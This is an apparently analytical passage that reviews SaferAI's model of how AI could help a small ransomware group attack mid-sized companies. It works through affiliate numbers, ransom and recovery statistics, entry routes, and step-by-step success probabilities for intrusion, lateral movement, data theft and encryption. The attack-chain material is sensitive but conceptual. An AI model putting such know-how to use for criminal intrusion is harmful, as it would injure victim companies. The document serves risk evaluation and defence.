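- LockBit had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims over four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year.
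- In early 2025, after police had disrupted LockBit, 75 affiliates had used its portal and the brand carried out about 110 attacks in four months. That is between four and five per affiliate per year.
- Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least 12 successful attacks, one over three years and the other over two, which makes four and six a year.

Most of these rates are a third of the expected figure or less. LockBit's averages are also close to those of the two convicted men, as one would expect if many affiliates worked alone or in pairs. The comparison is not conclusive. LockBit's records may miss many attacks because affiliates can work for several brands at once, some registered affiliates may have done nothing, and the convicted men may have had partners.

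SaferAI reads the same records differently. It treats three or four successes a year as one person's output, multiplies by ten to get a group's output, and estimates 350 attempts a year. But elsewhere it defines an affiliate as the whole group. If each LockBit affiliate was a group, the same figures give about 35 attempts a year. The cases of the two convicted men are some evidence for the per-person reading, but weak evidence for a tenfold difference.

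Chats and records leaked from ransomware gangs, such as Conti's in 2022 and Black Basta's in 2025, could provide more direct evidence. An evaluator would have to separate the gang's own staff from affiliates who rented its software, because treating a whole gang as one affiliate would exaggerate the team's size.

If most affiliates are small, the scenario can still describe the larger ones accurately, but it covers less of the crime. Suppose each of the 500 smaller affiliates makes only 50 attempts a year. Together they make 25,000, compared with 30,000 from 200 ten-person groups making 150 each. AI may also affect the two kinds of affiliate differently. A ten-person group can already divide the work among specialists, but someone working alone has to do everything and may gain more from an AI system that covers the skills they lack. An evaluator who models only the ten-person group would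 miss that gain.

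## Which victims does the attacker choose, and what does it want from them?

The ten attackers in SaferAI's scenario need a regular income, so they look for companies that can pay a substantial ransom but are easier to break into than a large corporation. Their choice of victim largely determines how much damage each attack does, and their use of double extortion determines how many steps must succeed.

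### Companies that depend on their computers

The victims have 75 to 250 employees and $10m to $50m in annual revenue, which puts them at the "medium" end of the SME range. Murray and colleagues note that the European Union's definition starts at 50 employees and $2m. SaferAI wanted companies with enough revenue to make an average ransom of about $100,000 realistic.

The group especially targets companies that rely on IT for their daily operations, such as those in logistics, manufacturing and retail. These examples don't fit well in the "data-rich" group of targets, where the scenario belongs, because SaferAI put transport and critical manufacturing in other groups. Experts will expect stolen records to matter most if they picture a clinic, but halted operations if they picture a factory.

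Dependence on IT doesn't reliably make a company pay, either. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the security company Sophos, of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Among organisations whose data the attackers encrypted, 48% paid. The share was 53% in distribution and transport, 43% in manufacturing and 32% in retail, the lowest of any sector.

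### What changes with size

Larger companies face larger demands, presumably because criminals look up what a victim can afford. The table compares medians from the 2026 survey with those from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2025* (2025).

| Annual revenue | Demand, 2025 survey | Payment, 2025 survey | Demand, 2026 survey | Payment, 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m to $50m (2026: all under $50m) | $110,000 | $106,000 | $140,000 | $50,000 |
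| $50m to $250m | $347,000 | $169,000 | $214,000 | $305,000 |
| $250m to $500m | $1.9m | $1.0m | $1.4m | $2.0m |
| $500m to $1bn | $2.5m | $1.9m | $0.6m | $0.5m |
| $1bn to $5bn | $5.0m | $3.0m | $2.3m | $1.3m |
| Over $5bn | $5.5m | $2.0m | $5.7m | $5.7m |

The smallest companies' payments may have fallen by less than the reported half. The 2026 band has no lower limit, so it can include companies too small for SaferAI's scenario, and only 88 companies in it reported a payment.

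Among small companies that reported both the demand and the payment in 2026, the typical one paid 95% of what the criminals asked. The median payment was nevertheless nearly two-thirds below the median demand of $140,000. This is more likely because companies facing smaller demands were more willing to pay than because of negotiation. An evaluator who applied the typical 5% discount to the median demand would get $133,000, more than double the actual median payment.

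Recovery costs rise much more slowly with company size. In the 2025 survey they averaged $638,536 for companies with 100 to 250 employees and $1.83m for those with 1,000 to 5,000. At the midpoints of those ranges, that's about $3,600 per employee for the smaller companies and $600 for the larger ones.

The evidence that larger organisations have better defences is mixed. Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of medium-sized companies used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, compared with 87% of large ones. But the two Sophos surveys gave opposite results. In 2025, 45% of the smallest organisations stopped the attack before any encryption or extortion, compared with 32% of the largest. In 2026, 34% of the smallest and 46% of the largest did so. Defences seldom change that much in a year, so the reversal is more likely due to differences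 in the samples or the attackers.

Murray and colleagues also suggest, without giving a source, that attacks on smaller companies attract less police attention. The claim seems plausible for a single attack, but a group that attacks many small companies still leaves a lot of evidence. Police disrupted LockBit, whose affiliates attacked organisations of all sizes.

SaferAI's victims are still common, but they are no longer typical of the cases Coveware handles. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), the median victim in the second quarter of 2026 had 750 employees, up 50% in three months and three times SaferAI's upper limit. Companies with 101 to 1,000 employees were the largest group, at 35% of cases. Coveware reports that smaller companies are more likely to be breached through unpatched weaknesses and compromised remote access,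 while large ones face more targeted attacks on their login systems. This supports pairing SaferAI's victims with its entry route.

### Median and mean ransoms

The $100,000 ransom in the scenario description is close to the median payment of $106,310 that the 2025 Sophos survey found for companies with $10m to $50m in revenue. But an evaluator needs the mean to calculate total harm, because the total is the number of payments multiplied by the mean payment. If nine companies pay $100,000 and a tenth pays $4.6m, the median is $100,000 but the mean is $550,000.

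Murray and colleagues use a mean payment of $550,000 in their calculation. They inferred it from an earlier Sophos survey, in which companies of this size reported a mean demand of $1.7m and a median of $330,000, a ratio of about five. Multiplying the 2025 median payment by that ratio gives roughly $550,000. This assumes that the ratio of mean to median is the same for payments as for demands, and that it did not change between the two surveys.

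The ratio for small companies looks high. In the same earlier survey, the mean demand across organisations of all sizes was only about 2.2 times the median, and demands should vary less among companies of similar size. A few enormous demands may have distorted it. A ratio of 2.2 would give a mean payment of about $230,000.

The ratio of mean to median payment varies widely between quarters in Coveware's records. In the third quarter of 2025, the mean was $376,941 and the median $140,000, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, a ratio of 2.7. In the next quarter, Coveware by Veeam reported $591,988 and $325,000, a ratio of 1.8. By the second quarter of 2026, the mean had risen to $1,880,612 and the median had fallen to $150,000, a ratio of 12.5. Coveware attributes the jump mainly to a few very large payments, many of them from law firms whose confidential records a gang had stolen.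 Depending on the quarter, the same method would put SaferAI's mean between $190,000 and $1.3m. Coveware's cases include companies of all sizes, so its ratios are only a rough guide to small companies.

Sources differ even on whether ransom payments are rising or falling. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that the average payment seen by Cowbell, an American cyber insurance company, fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that the median rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The Record attributes the rise to more gangs concentrating on larger victims. This is more plausible than the explanation in a summary by TodayOnChain, which credits a few very large payments,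 because these would barely move a median.

Estimators work from the description, so its wording matters. An expert who reads "average ransom" will probably take $100,000 as the mean. Another line gives an average payout of $330,000 and an average demand of $109,000, which would mean victims paid three times what the criminals asked for. The $330,000 seems to be the median demand from the earlier survey.

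### How many victims pay

Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay after a successful attack, based partly on Chainalysis's statement that about 30% of negotiations end in payment. The share of all victims who pay would be lower if some never negotiate.

Newer estimates of the share of victims who pay range from 19% to 48%. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives a payment rate of 19% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, down from a peak of 36% two years earlier. Among victims who suffered only data theft, 15% paid. Sophos's figure of 48% covers only organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted.

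Neither group is a random sample. Sophos asks about each organisation's most significant attack, which probably favours serious cases. Coveware's clients have hired a company that generally advises planning not to pay, and Coveware says its cases don't represent the market. Chainalysis put the payment rate for 2025 at 28%, between the Sophos and Coveware figures. But Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's 2024 rate as 63.8%, about twice Coveware's for that year, so the two companies can't be measuring the same thing.

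SaferAI needs the payment rate among victims of both theft and encryption, which none of these sources reports. Coveware's figures allow a rough estimate. Encryption or other disruption occurred in 42% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. If the other 58% were all theft-only cases and 15% of those victims paid, then about 25% of the encrypted or disrupted victims must have paid to bring the overall rate to 19%. The rate may be higher for smaller companies, since Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that high-volume attacks on mid-sized firms bring lower demands but an above-average payment rate. So the 30% assumption is probably a little high, but by much less than a comparison with the 19% overall rate would suggest.

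Victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted have good reason to be reluctant to pay. They get only a promise that the data will be deleted, whereas a company that buys a decryption key can test it immediately. When police seized LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted.

### Harm per attack and the group's income

With a mean payment of $550,000 and 30% of victims paying, the average ransom per successful attack is $165,000. Murray and colleagues add $650,000 for recovery, which brings the harm to $815,000. If the mean payment were $100,000, the average ransom would fall to $30,000 and the harm to $680,000, only 17% less.

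The group's income would fall much further. Its 200 attempts a year, at the scenario's 6.4% chance of success, produce about 13 successful attacks and four payments. A mean payment of $550,000 would bring in about $2.1m a year, but a mean of $100,000 would bring in less than $0.4m. After the operator takes 20%, the lower total leaves about $31,000 for each of the ten members, before they pay for servers and tools. Murray and colleagues assume that a Russian cybersecurity professional earns about $30,000 in a legal job. People might still risk prison for about the same pay, but they would have little financial reason to.

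The table shows how other assumptions affect the two totals, with recovery costs and the number of successful attacks held constant.

| Assumption about ransoms | Average ransom per successful attack | Harm per successful attack | Group's yearly ransom income |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI: $550,000 mean, 30% pay | $165,000 | $815,000 | $2.1m |
| $550,000 mean, 19% pay | $105,000 | $755,000 | $1.3m |
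| LockBit's American record | $53,000 | $703,000 | $0.7m |
| Sophos 2026 median of $50,000, scaled up to a mean with SaferAI's ratio, 19% pay | $49,000 | $699,000 | $0.6m |
| $100,000 mean, 30% pay | $30,000 | $680,000 | $0.4m |

The LockBit row does not depend on guesses about means or payment rates. Murray and colleagues list, as background, about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023, and $91m in ransoms. That averages $53,000 per attack, including attacks on victims who refused to pay, and is about a third of SaferAI's figure. One of the two convicted LockBit affiliates extorted $1.9m, or up to $158,000 per attack. However, police may be more likely to catch successful affiliates, so his record is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

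Total ransom payments provide some support for the higher mean. Murray and colleagues scale up their groups' income to all affiliates and get about $600m a year, reasonably close to the $813m that Chainalysis first reported for 2024 and later revised to $892m. With a mean payment of $100,000, the same calculation gives about $115m. However, the Chainalysis total includes huge payments from large corporations, and the calculation assumes that all affiliates earn about the same.

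Even if the mean is $550,000, many groups would have poor years. Suppose payments follow the earlier example, with nine in ten at $100,000 and the tenth at $4.6m. A group that receives four payments a year has about a one-in-three chance of getting a large one. In a year without one, it makes $400,000. Real payments are less extreme, but a ten-person team that depends on rare windfalls needs savings or another source of income. Murray and colleagues seem aware of the problem, because one of their estimates of the number of attempts assumes that the group needs about 12 payments a year to stay motivated, although in their final figures it receives four.

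The harm estimate depends much more on recovery costs, which make up $650,000 (80%) of the $815,000. The $650,000 is a rounded mean from the 2025 Sophos survey and covers downtime, staff time, equipment and lost business, but not the ransom. A typical victim loses much less. In the 2026 survey, the mean recovery cost across companies of all sizes was $1.7m, while the median was $375,000. If the ratio is similar among small companies, their median would be about $140,000.

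Other sources give very different means. Murray and colleagues cite an earlier Sophos figure of $1.5m for companies with $10m to $50m in revenue, which would double the estimated harm per attack. Using data from the cyber insurer Coalition would cut the estimate by about three-quarters. DIGIT reports that the average loss in Coalition's 2025 data was $205,000 when criminals stole data and $138,000 when they only encrypted it. Insurance claims may leave out some of the lost business that Sophos asks about, while Sophos' focus on each organisation's worst attack probably pushes its figures up. Choosing between these sources changes the result far more than choosing between a $100,000 and a $550,000 ransom.

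### How intent changes the steps

SaferAI gives its double-extortion group a 90% chance of collecting the data, an 85% chance of getting it out of the network and an 80% chance of encrypting the victim's systems, if the earlier steps succeed.

If the group gave up encryption, its overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 8.0%. If it gave up theft instead, it would no longer need the two data steps, and the chance would rise to about 8.4%. Both figures keep the chances of completing the other steps the same, which is probably wrong. SaferAI sets the chance of moving through the network at 65% partly because some companies isolate their backups. A group that only steals customer files doesn't need to reach the backups. If that chance were 80%, the top of SaferAI's range, a theft-only attack would have a nearly 10% chance of success.

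An attacker that wants disruption rather than money can skip the theft, and it doesn't need a working decryption key, a negotiator or a way to launder the proceeds. If it faced the same defences, its success rate in SaferAI's model would be 8.4%, the same as for encryption alone. It would probably choose different victims, though, because it cares about the consequences of a stoppage rather than the victim's ability to pay. A small water utility might interest it more than a profitable retailer. The harm would not include a ransom, but recovery could cost more because no victim could buy a key. AI that helps criminals estimate a company's income or write better extortion messages would add little to this kind of attack.

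### Attacks that succeed in part

Because SaferAI's model requires every step to work, it counts an attack as a failure if the group steals a company's data but can't encrypt anything, even though the company has to investigate the breach and may still pay a ransom.

SaferAI's own probabilities give an idea of how much this leaves out. About 10.4% of attempts get far enough for the group to try both theft and encryption. Assuming that one can succeed without the other, the attempts divide as follows:

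- 6.4% achieve both.
- 2.0% achieve only encryption.
- 1.6% achieve only theft.
- 0.5% achieve neither.

For every 100 successes, the model counts about 56 partial successes as failures. If each partial success cost the victim half the usual recovery bill and no ransom, including them would add about 22% to total harm.

The model leaves out partial attacks, but its recovery cost comes from a Sophos average that Murray and colleagues acknowledge may include them. Sophos asked every victim about recovery costs, including those that stopped the attack before encryption, so the average probably understates the cost of a complete attack.

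A failed theft may not ruin the extortion, either. Murray and colleagues cite the ransomware group Ghost as an example of a similar attacker. Ghost often claims in its ransom notes that it will sell stolen data, but the FBI has seen it download only limited amounts. A victim without good records of what left its network can't easily tell that the threat is empty.

### Is double extortion still the usual method?

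In Coalition's insurance claims, 70% of ransomware attacks in 2025 involved both data theft and encryption. Coveware's records suggest a move away from encryption since then. The share of its cases with encryption or other disruption fell from 58% to 42% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the share with theft rose slightly, from 73% to 76%. The share of second-quarter cases with both theft and disruption could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 42%.

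Sophos found almost the opposite. In its 2026 survey, 2% of victims faced extortion without encryption, down from 6% a year earlier, and among the smallest organisations the share fell from 13% to 3%. Of the smallest, 15% reported both encryption and theft, while 48% reported encryption alone. Some of the gap may come from the survey question, since an IT manager might not call pure data theft a ransomware attack. Small companies may also fail to notice data theft, as Sophos suggests. Several of the gangs behind the recent thefts in Coveware's cases also target law firms or data in cloud services, not the factories and warehouses in SaferAI's scenario.

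The group has a financial reason to keep encrypting. In 100 attempts, double extortion would succeed 6.4 times and bring in about 1.6 payments if a quarter of victims pay. Theft alone would succeed 8.0 times but bring in 1.2 payments at Coveware's 15% payment rate. With theft alone, the group would need a third more attempts to earn the same, assuming equal ransoms. Skipping encryption might save enough time for those extra attempts in some companies, but SaferAI already treats encryption as quick and automated.

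The ransoms are unlikely to be equal, and the method that pays better seems to depend on the victim. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that in late 2025, the largest settlements in Coveware's cases typically came from companies that needed their systems back. Two quarters later, they came from law firms that wanted to keep their clients' information confidential. A company that depends on its computers to fill orders is more like the first group.

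## How does the attacker get in, and what defences does it meet?

SaferAI's group breaks in through an internet-facing system, such as a mail server, a firewall or a remote-access device, that has a publicly known weakness. The supplier has released a security update, or patch, but the company hasn't installed it. Criminals can study the patch to see what it fixes, then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Murray and colleagues cite NCSC's findings that an exploit usually reaches criminal forums within a week of the patch, while about 10% of devices may still be unpatched four months later. Some gangs use weaknesses that suppliers don't know about yet, but finding these is expensive, and most gangs don't need them because so many devices are unpatched.

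### How common is each way in?

SaferAI relied on Sophos' 2025 survey, in which companies with 100 to 250 employees attributed 29% of ransomware attacks to exploited weaknesses and 30% to stolen login details. SaferAI also used the 29% to estimate how many groups fit the scenario. A year later, Sophos found that exploited weaknesses had fallen from the most common cause to the fourth most common across companies of all sizes.

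| Way in | 2025 survey, 100 to 250 employees | 2025 survey, all sizes | 2026 survey, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited weakness | 29% | 32% | 18% |
| Stolen login details | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Malicious email | 20% | 19% | 26% |
| Phishing | 12% | 18% | 24% |

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found the opposite trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that exploited weaknesses started 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen login details fell from 22% to 13%.

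Verizon covers all breaches and Sophos only ransomware, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Ransomware made up 48% of Verizon's breaches, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). If exploited weaknesses started 18% of those, they must have started about 43% of the rest to produce Verizon's overall figure of 31%. That is possible, but the two sources may also classify causes differently. Sophos asks IT managers for the root cause, whereas Verizon combines data from investigators, police and national response teams. One attack can also involve several methods. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* notes that attackers misused login details at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that started that way. An IT manager may report a stolen password as the root cause without knowing that the attacker took it from an unpatched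 device.

SaferAI's choice still looks reasonable, because Sophos and Verizon both report that attackers commonly get in by exploiting weaknesses. But the scenario probably covers less than a third of ransomware attacks on small companies, and probably less than a fifth if Sophos' newer figures apply to companies of that size.

The wording of the entry route also needs care, because "breaks in through an internet-facing system" could describe an attacker who exploits a weakness or one who logs in. Among attacks that Sophos traced to an exposed application or system, 59% used stolen login details and 31% used an exploited weakness. An expert who overlooks the word "unpatched" could easily picture an attacker logging in with stolen details.

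### Which AI skills matter for each route?

If the attacker exploits unpatched systems, AI could compare a patch with the older software to find the weakness, write an exploit, or fix one that fails on a particular device. If the attacker sends phishing emails, AI could research an employee's job, imitate a supplier's style or keep up a conversation. An AI system could be very good at one kind of task and mediocre at the other, and a safeguard that stops it writing exploits might do nothing about fraudulent emails.

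Logging in with stolen details takes less of either skill. Criminals can buy the details from a broker. Help Net Security reports that among ransomware victims whose login details had leaked before the attack, half had suffered the leak within the previous 95 days. AI might help pick out the logins in a large batch that belong to suitable companies, but the attacker mainly needs money.

The deception routes are changing too. Verizon (2026) found that in simulated phishing, the median rate of successful clicks was 40% higher for phone-based approaches, such as calls and texts, than for email. A test of how well AI writes emails would not measure the benefit of AI that can hold a phone call. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) says that attackers already routinely use AI to polish phishing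 emails. This may make it harder to keep AI out of the baseline for a phishing scenario.

SaferAI links the entry step to a test in which AI must find, exploit or repair real software weaknesses. That test fits the SME scenario fairly well, but Murray and colleagues found no suitable test for social engineering (deceiving people into giving access, as in phishing). An evaluator who changed the entry route to phishing would therefore need new evidence about AI as well as a new success rate.

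The new success rate would depend on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a criminal emails 50 employees of one company, and each has a 2% chance of falling for it. If their reactions are independent and nobody raises the alarm, the chance that at least one employee falls for it is about 64%. If AI raises each employee's chance to 3%, the chance of getting into the company rises to about 78%. The uplift is a factor of 1.5 per email but about 1.2 per company, and SaferAI's definition of an attempt requires the per-company figure.

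### What does a 60% chance of entry mean?

SaferAI gives its group a 60% chance of getting into a company once the group has scanned the internet and found that the company has a vulnerable system. The chance would be much lower for a randomly chosen company. If 5% of companies had a vulnerable system, the group could get into 60% of those, or 3% of all companies.

Murray and colleagues set the chance of success at 100% for two earlier steps, finding a target and preparing the tools. A company can do little to stop outsiders from scanning its public systems, and it has no influence over what criminals buy or build. If the group fails at either step, it never makes an attempt, which lowers the number of attempts rather than the success rate.

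Entry can still fail if a filter in front of the company's system blocks the attack or if the exploit is unreliable. Murray and colleagues cite the security company Qualys, which counted over 7,000 weaknesses in 2023 that had demonstration exploit code, often of low quality. Only 206, or 0.77% of all that year's weaknesses, had code that was ready for use in attacks and very likely to work. A group that sticks to these could get in more than 60% of the time. But trying an exploit takes little effort, so groups may also try less reliable ones. SaferAI's range for the entry step is therefore wide, from 25% to 90%.

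The 60% is the chance that an exploit works on a vulnerable company, so general improvements in patching would hardly affect it. If half the vulnerable companies patched their systems tomorrow, the group would have fewer potential victims but the same chance of success against each one that remained. SaferAI assumes that victims are plentiful, so the number of attempts wouldn't fall much either. An evaluator who lowers the 60% because "companies are patching faster" is confusing it with the chance that a company is vulnerable.

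An AI system that finds vulnerable companies faster should increase attempts, while one that writes more reliable exploits should increase the chance of entry. AI that discovers weaknesses unknown to the supplier would let attackers into even companies that install every patch. The scenario excludes these companies, so the evaluator would need to change the scenario's description before estimating that effect.

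### How well does the victim defend itself?

SaferAI describes the victim's security using the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), which the US Department of Energy developed for energy companies but others can use. The model divides security into ten domains, such as managing vulnerabilities, controlling access and responding to incidents, and gives each its own maturity indicator level (MIL), from MIL0 to MIL3. At MIL1, a company carries out the basic practices in a domain but may do so ad hoc, depending on who is doing the work. At MIL2, it follows a more complete set of practices, documents them and gives them adequate resources.

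The victim in SaferAI's scenario is at MIL1 in every domain and MIL2 in some, but Murray and colleagues don't say which. Which domains are at MIL2 matters because a company with well-resourced incident response might catch an intruder that a company with well-documented supplier contracts would miss.

Even with a full list of ratings, experts would know little about a company's actual defences, because C2M2 measures how established the company's practices are. Of two companies at MIL1, one may patch its firewall within a week because its IT manager is conscientious, while the other may take six months. Two other standards are more concrete. Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certification for organisations of any size. Implementation Group 1 is the most basic set of measures in the CIS Controls, a list of defences from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, and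 is meant for organisations with little security expertise.

| | C2M2 at MIL1 | Cyber Essentials | CIS Implementation Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Fix important weaknesses, with no deadline | Within 14 days for serious weaknesses | At least monthly, with automatic updates |
| Multi-factor authentication | No specific requirement | For cloud services | For remote access and administrators |
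| Backups | Available, but arrangements may be ad hoc | Recommended, not required | Automatic, with an isolated copy |

A company that fully met Cyber Essentials would rarely qualify as a victim in SaferAI's scenario. If criminals have an exploit a week after the patch is released and the company installs the patch on day 14, the criminals have about seven days to attack. With monthly patching, they could have over three weeks. Neither standard requires a company to divide its internal network into sections, so an intruder who got in might still spread easily.

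A few specific facts would be enough to describe the company's defences, so an evaluator doesn't have to adopt a whole standard. For example, the company might install patches on internet-facing systems after about 60 days, require multi-factor authentication for remote access but not for internal administrator accounts, and keep its only backup connected to the network. Experts could still disagree about the group's chances, but they would be thinking about the same company. Specific defences would also make it easier to compare the scenario with tests of AI on simulated networks.

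### Turning defences into probabilities

For each step of the attack, Murray and colleagues listed the defences that MITRE recommends, considered which ones a small company would probably have, and looked for statistics on how well they work. They then chose a most likely value and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they considered a value outside the range unlikely but possible. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the model.

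| Step | What the group has to do | Most likely chance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break into the exposed system | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own code on the company's machines | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find valuable data, important systems and backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to enough other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
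| Collection | Gather sensitive files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | Keep in contact with the machines it has taken over | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out of the network | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt the company's systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives the scenario's overall chance of success:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064, or 6.4%

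Only 21% of attempts get past the first three steps, and about 30% of those complete the remaining six. This fits reasonably well with SaferAI's separate estimate of the group's workload, in which a quarter of attempts last the full ten person-days.

The evidence behind the values varies a lot. For lateral movement, where isolated backups are the main obstacle, Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which 34% of companies had a backup physically separated from the internet. Their estimate of 65% is close to the 66% of companies without one, although they don't say they calculated it that way. For command and control, they found no figures on how often small companies block an intruder's communications, so they relied on the argument that most allow nearly all outgoing traffic.

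Some of the statistics don't measure the attacker's chance of success. One security company reported that its tool for spotting lateral movement had caught 44% of the ransomware attacks in its data. This shows at what stage the company tends to notice attacks, but not how often attackers get through that stage unnoticed. Its customers also pay for monitoring, which many small companies don't do.

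Detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it, either. In Sophos' 2026 survey, 61% of victims said their firewall had identified the attack before the ransomware ran, yet criminals still encrypted data in half of those cases. Where the firewall missed the attack completely, they encrypted data in 71% of cases. Detection seems to help, but much less than an expert would expect if they assumed the company acts on every warning. SaferAI similarly notes that the victims it models may own monitoring software but have nobody available to respond to its alerts.

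Murray and colleagues support the 80% for encryption partly with a finding that 58% of attempts to restore from backups fail, but those attempts happen after the group has encrypted the data. According to Sophos, 66% of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover it in 2026, so good backups don't prevent encryption. They reduce the cost of recovery and the pressure to pay, which SaferAI estimates separately. If experts also lower the chance of encryption because the victim has good backups, they count the same defence more than once.

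### Avoiding double counting

Murray and colleagues left three ATT&CK tactics out of the SME scenario to prevent this kind of error:

- **Persistence**, or keeping access after a restart or a password change, is common but not essential if the group works quickly. One analysis they cite found that attackers took about 17 hours on average to reach the ransom stage.
- **Credential access**, or stealing passwords inside the network, overlaps with gaining administrator rights, since a stolen administrator password is one of the main ways to get them.
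- **Defense evasion**, or avoiding detection, already affects other steps, such as the 50% chance of running code, which allows for antivirus software catching some of it.

If SaferAI had added evasion as a separate step with an 80% chance of success, the overall success rate would have fallen from 6.4% to 5.1%, even though the group would have faced the same defences.

Leaving out a separate step for evasion makes uplift harder for experts to estimate. AI that disguises malicious code well could improve the group's chances of running code, spreading through the network and encrypting files, so an expert has to remember to raise all three probabilities. An expert who raises only the most obvious one will underestimate AI's effect.

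The remaining steps can still overlap. Murray and colleagues cite the same finding, that about half of companies have advanced monitoring software, when they discuss running code, discovery and lateral movement. Monitoring plausibly matters at each step, but the companies that remain at the later steps are no longer typical, because many of those with good monitoring have already stopped the attack.

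Each probability has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose half of companies watch their networks closely and half don't. An intruder has a 20% chance of success at each of two steps against the first group and an 80% chance at each against the second. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But the intruder completes both steps against 4% of the first group and 64% of the second, which averages 34%. Among companies where the first step worked, the chance of completing the second is 68%, which is the figure an expert should give for that step.

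Using ordinary averages this way makes the overall success rate too low. Murray and colleagues know that the steps depend on one another, and they explicitly assume that the group already has administrator rights when they reason about discovery and file collection. Running code is harder to treat this way because, although they list it second, the group has to do it again on each new machine. Part of its 50% therefore depends on lateral movement, which comes three steps later.

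### Does the description match the numbers?

SaferAI tells its experts that the victim "generally implements the cybersecurity fundamentals well" and defends well against the most common kinds of attack. The reasoning behind the probabilities suggests a weaker company. Its network often has no internal divisions, it is slow to patch important servers, and an intruder can often reach its backups. It also has few security staff and probably doesn't use multi-factor authentication. The attacker's entry route, an unpatched internet-facing system, also fits SaferAI's description poorly because it is one of the most common ways in.

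The MIL1 rating seems to fit this weaker company better than the sentence about fundamentals does, since a company can reach MIL1 with ad hoc practices. An expert who gives more weight to the sentence might put the chance of gaining administrator rights at 50% instead of 70%, and the chance of spreading at 45% instead of 65%. Those changes would cut the overall success rate from 6.4% to about 3.2% and leave AI more room to help. Perfect AI assistance at those two steps could multiply the success rate by at most 2.2 with SaferAI's values, but by up to 4.4 with the lower ones.

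The two accounts would be consistent if the description covers a typical target and the probabilities cover only the companies the group ends up attacking. A company that has left a known weakness open on its firewall has probably neglected other defences too. This would justify assuming weaker defences in the later steps, but SaferAI would need to tell its experts that the probabilities refer only to these companies.

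Recent evidence supports parts of both pictures. Among victims with 100 to 250 employees in Sophos' 2026 survey, 43% said they had too few security experts watching their systems, which fits SaferAI's reasoning. But among victims of all sizes whose attack began with stolen login details, 97% had multi-factor authentication in some form. Sophos (2026) also reports that multi-factor authentication was lacking in 59% of the cases in its *Active Adversary* report. Both figures can be true if companies protect some accounts but not others. An evaluator should therefore specify which accounts have the protection, because "uses multi-factor authentication" could describe almost any victim.

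### What if defenders use AI too?

SaferAI holds the victim's defences constant while estimating what happens as attackers get better AI. In practice, defenders will get better AI at the same time. Software suppliers can use it to find weaknesses before criminals do, and security companies can use it to sort through alerts that a small company has no staff to read.

Sophos reports that the share of ransomware attacks that began with an exploited weakness fell from 32% to 18%. It attributes the fall partly to AI finding flaws for defenders and partly to investment in patching. However, Sophos sells security products, and its survey doesn't test this explanation. Sophos also warns that AI could push the share back up within a year.

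Verizon's data on patching suggest the opposite. Help Net Security reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the weaknesses on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the weaknesses that organisations fixed, so typical exposure may be longer. Verizon blames the growing number of weaknesses, which AI is likely to increase further.

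Verizon also suggested that the rise in exploitation could mean criminals were already using AI to find and exploit more weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the data end in October 2025, which Help Net Security notes was before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The data are therefore better evidence of slow patching than of AI's effect.

The gap between the announcement of a weakness and the first attacks may be shrinking. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports Verizon's claim that AI has cut it "from months to hours in some cases". This is a statement about the fastest cases, not a measured average, and NCSC was already describing a gap of less than a week in 2023. How much the change matters depends on how quickly the victim patches:

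| Company installs the patch after | Days exposed if the exploit takes a week | Days exposed if the exploit takes hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | About 5 |
| 14 days | 7 | About 14 |
| 43 days | 36 | About 43 |

Faster exploits mainly raise the risk for companies that patch promptly. They lengthen the exposure of a company that takes 43 days to patch by only about a fifth, and slow companies are the ones SaferAI's group already attacks. Faster exploits may therefore mainly add better-run companies to the possible victims, which neither the 60% chance of entry nor the description of the defences would reflect.

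The effect of better defences also depends on whether attackers can see them. If half of small companies used AI to patch within hours, the group could scan to see which ones to avoid. It could probably still find 200 others to attack in a year, and would still succeed about 13 times. If half instead installed AI monitoring that cut the group's chance of running code from 50% to 25%, the group would waste attempts on monitored companies because it couldn't see the monitoring from outside. Its successes would fall to fewer than ten.

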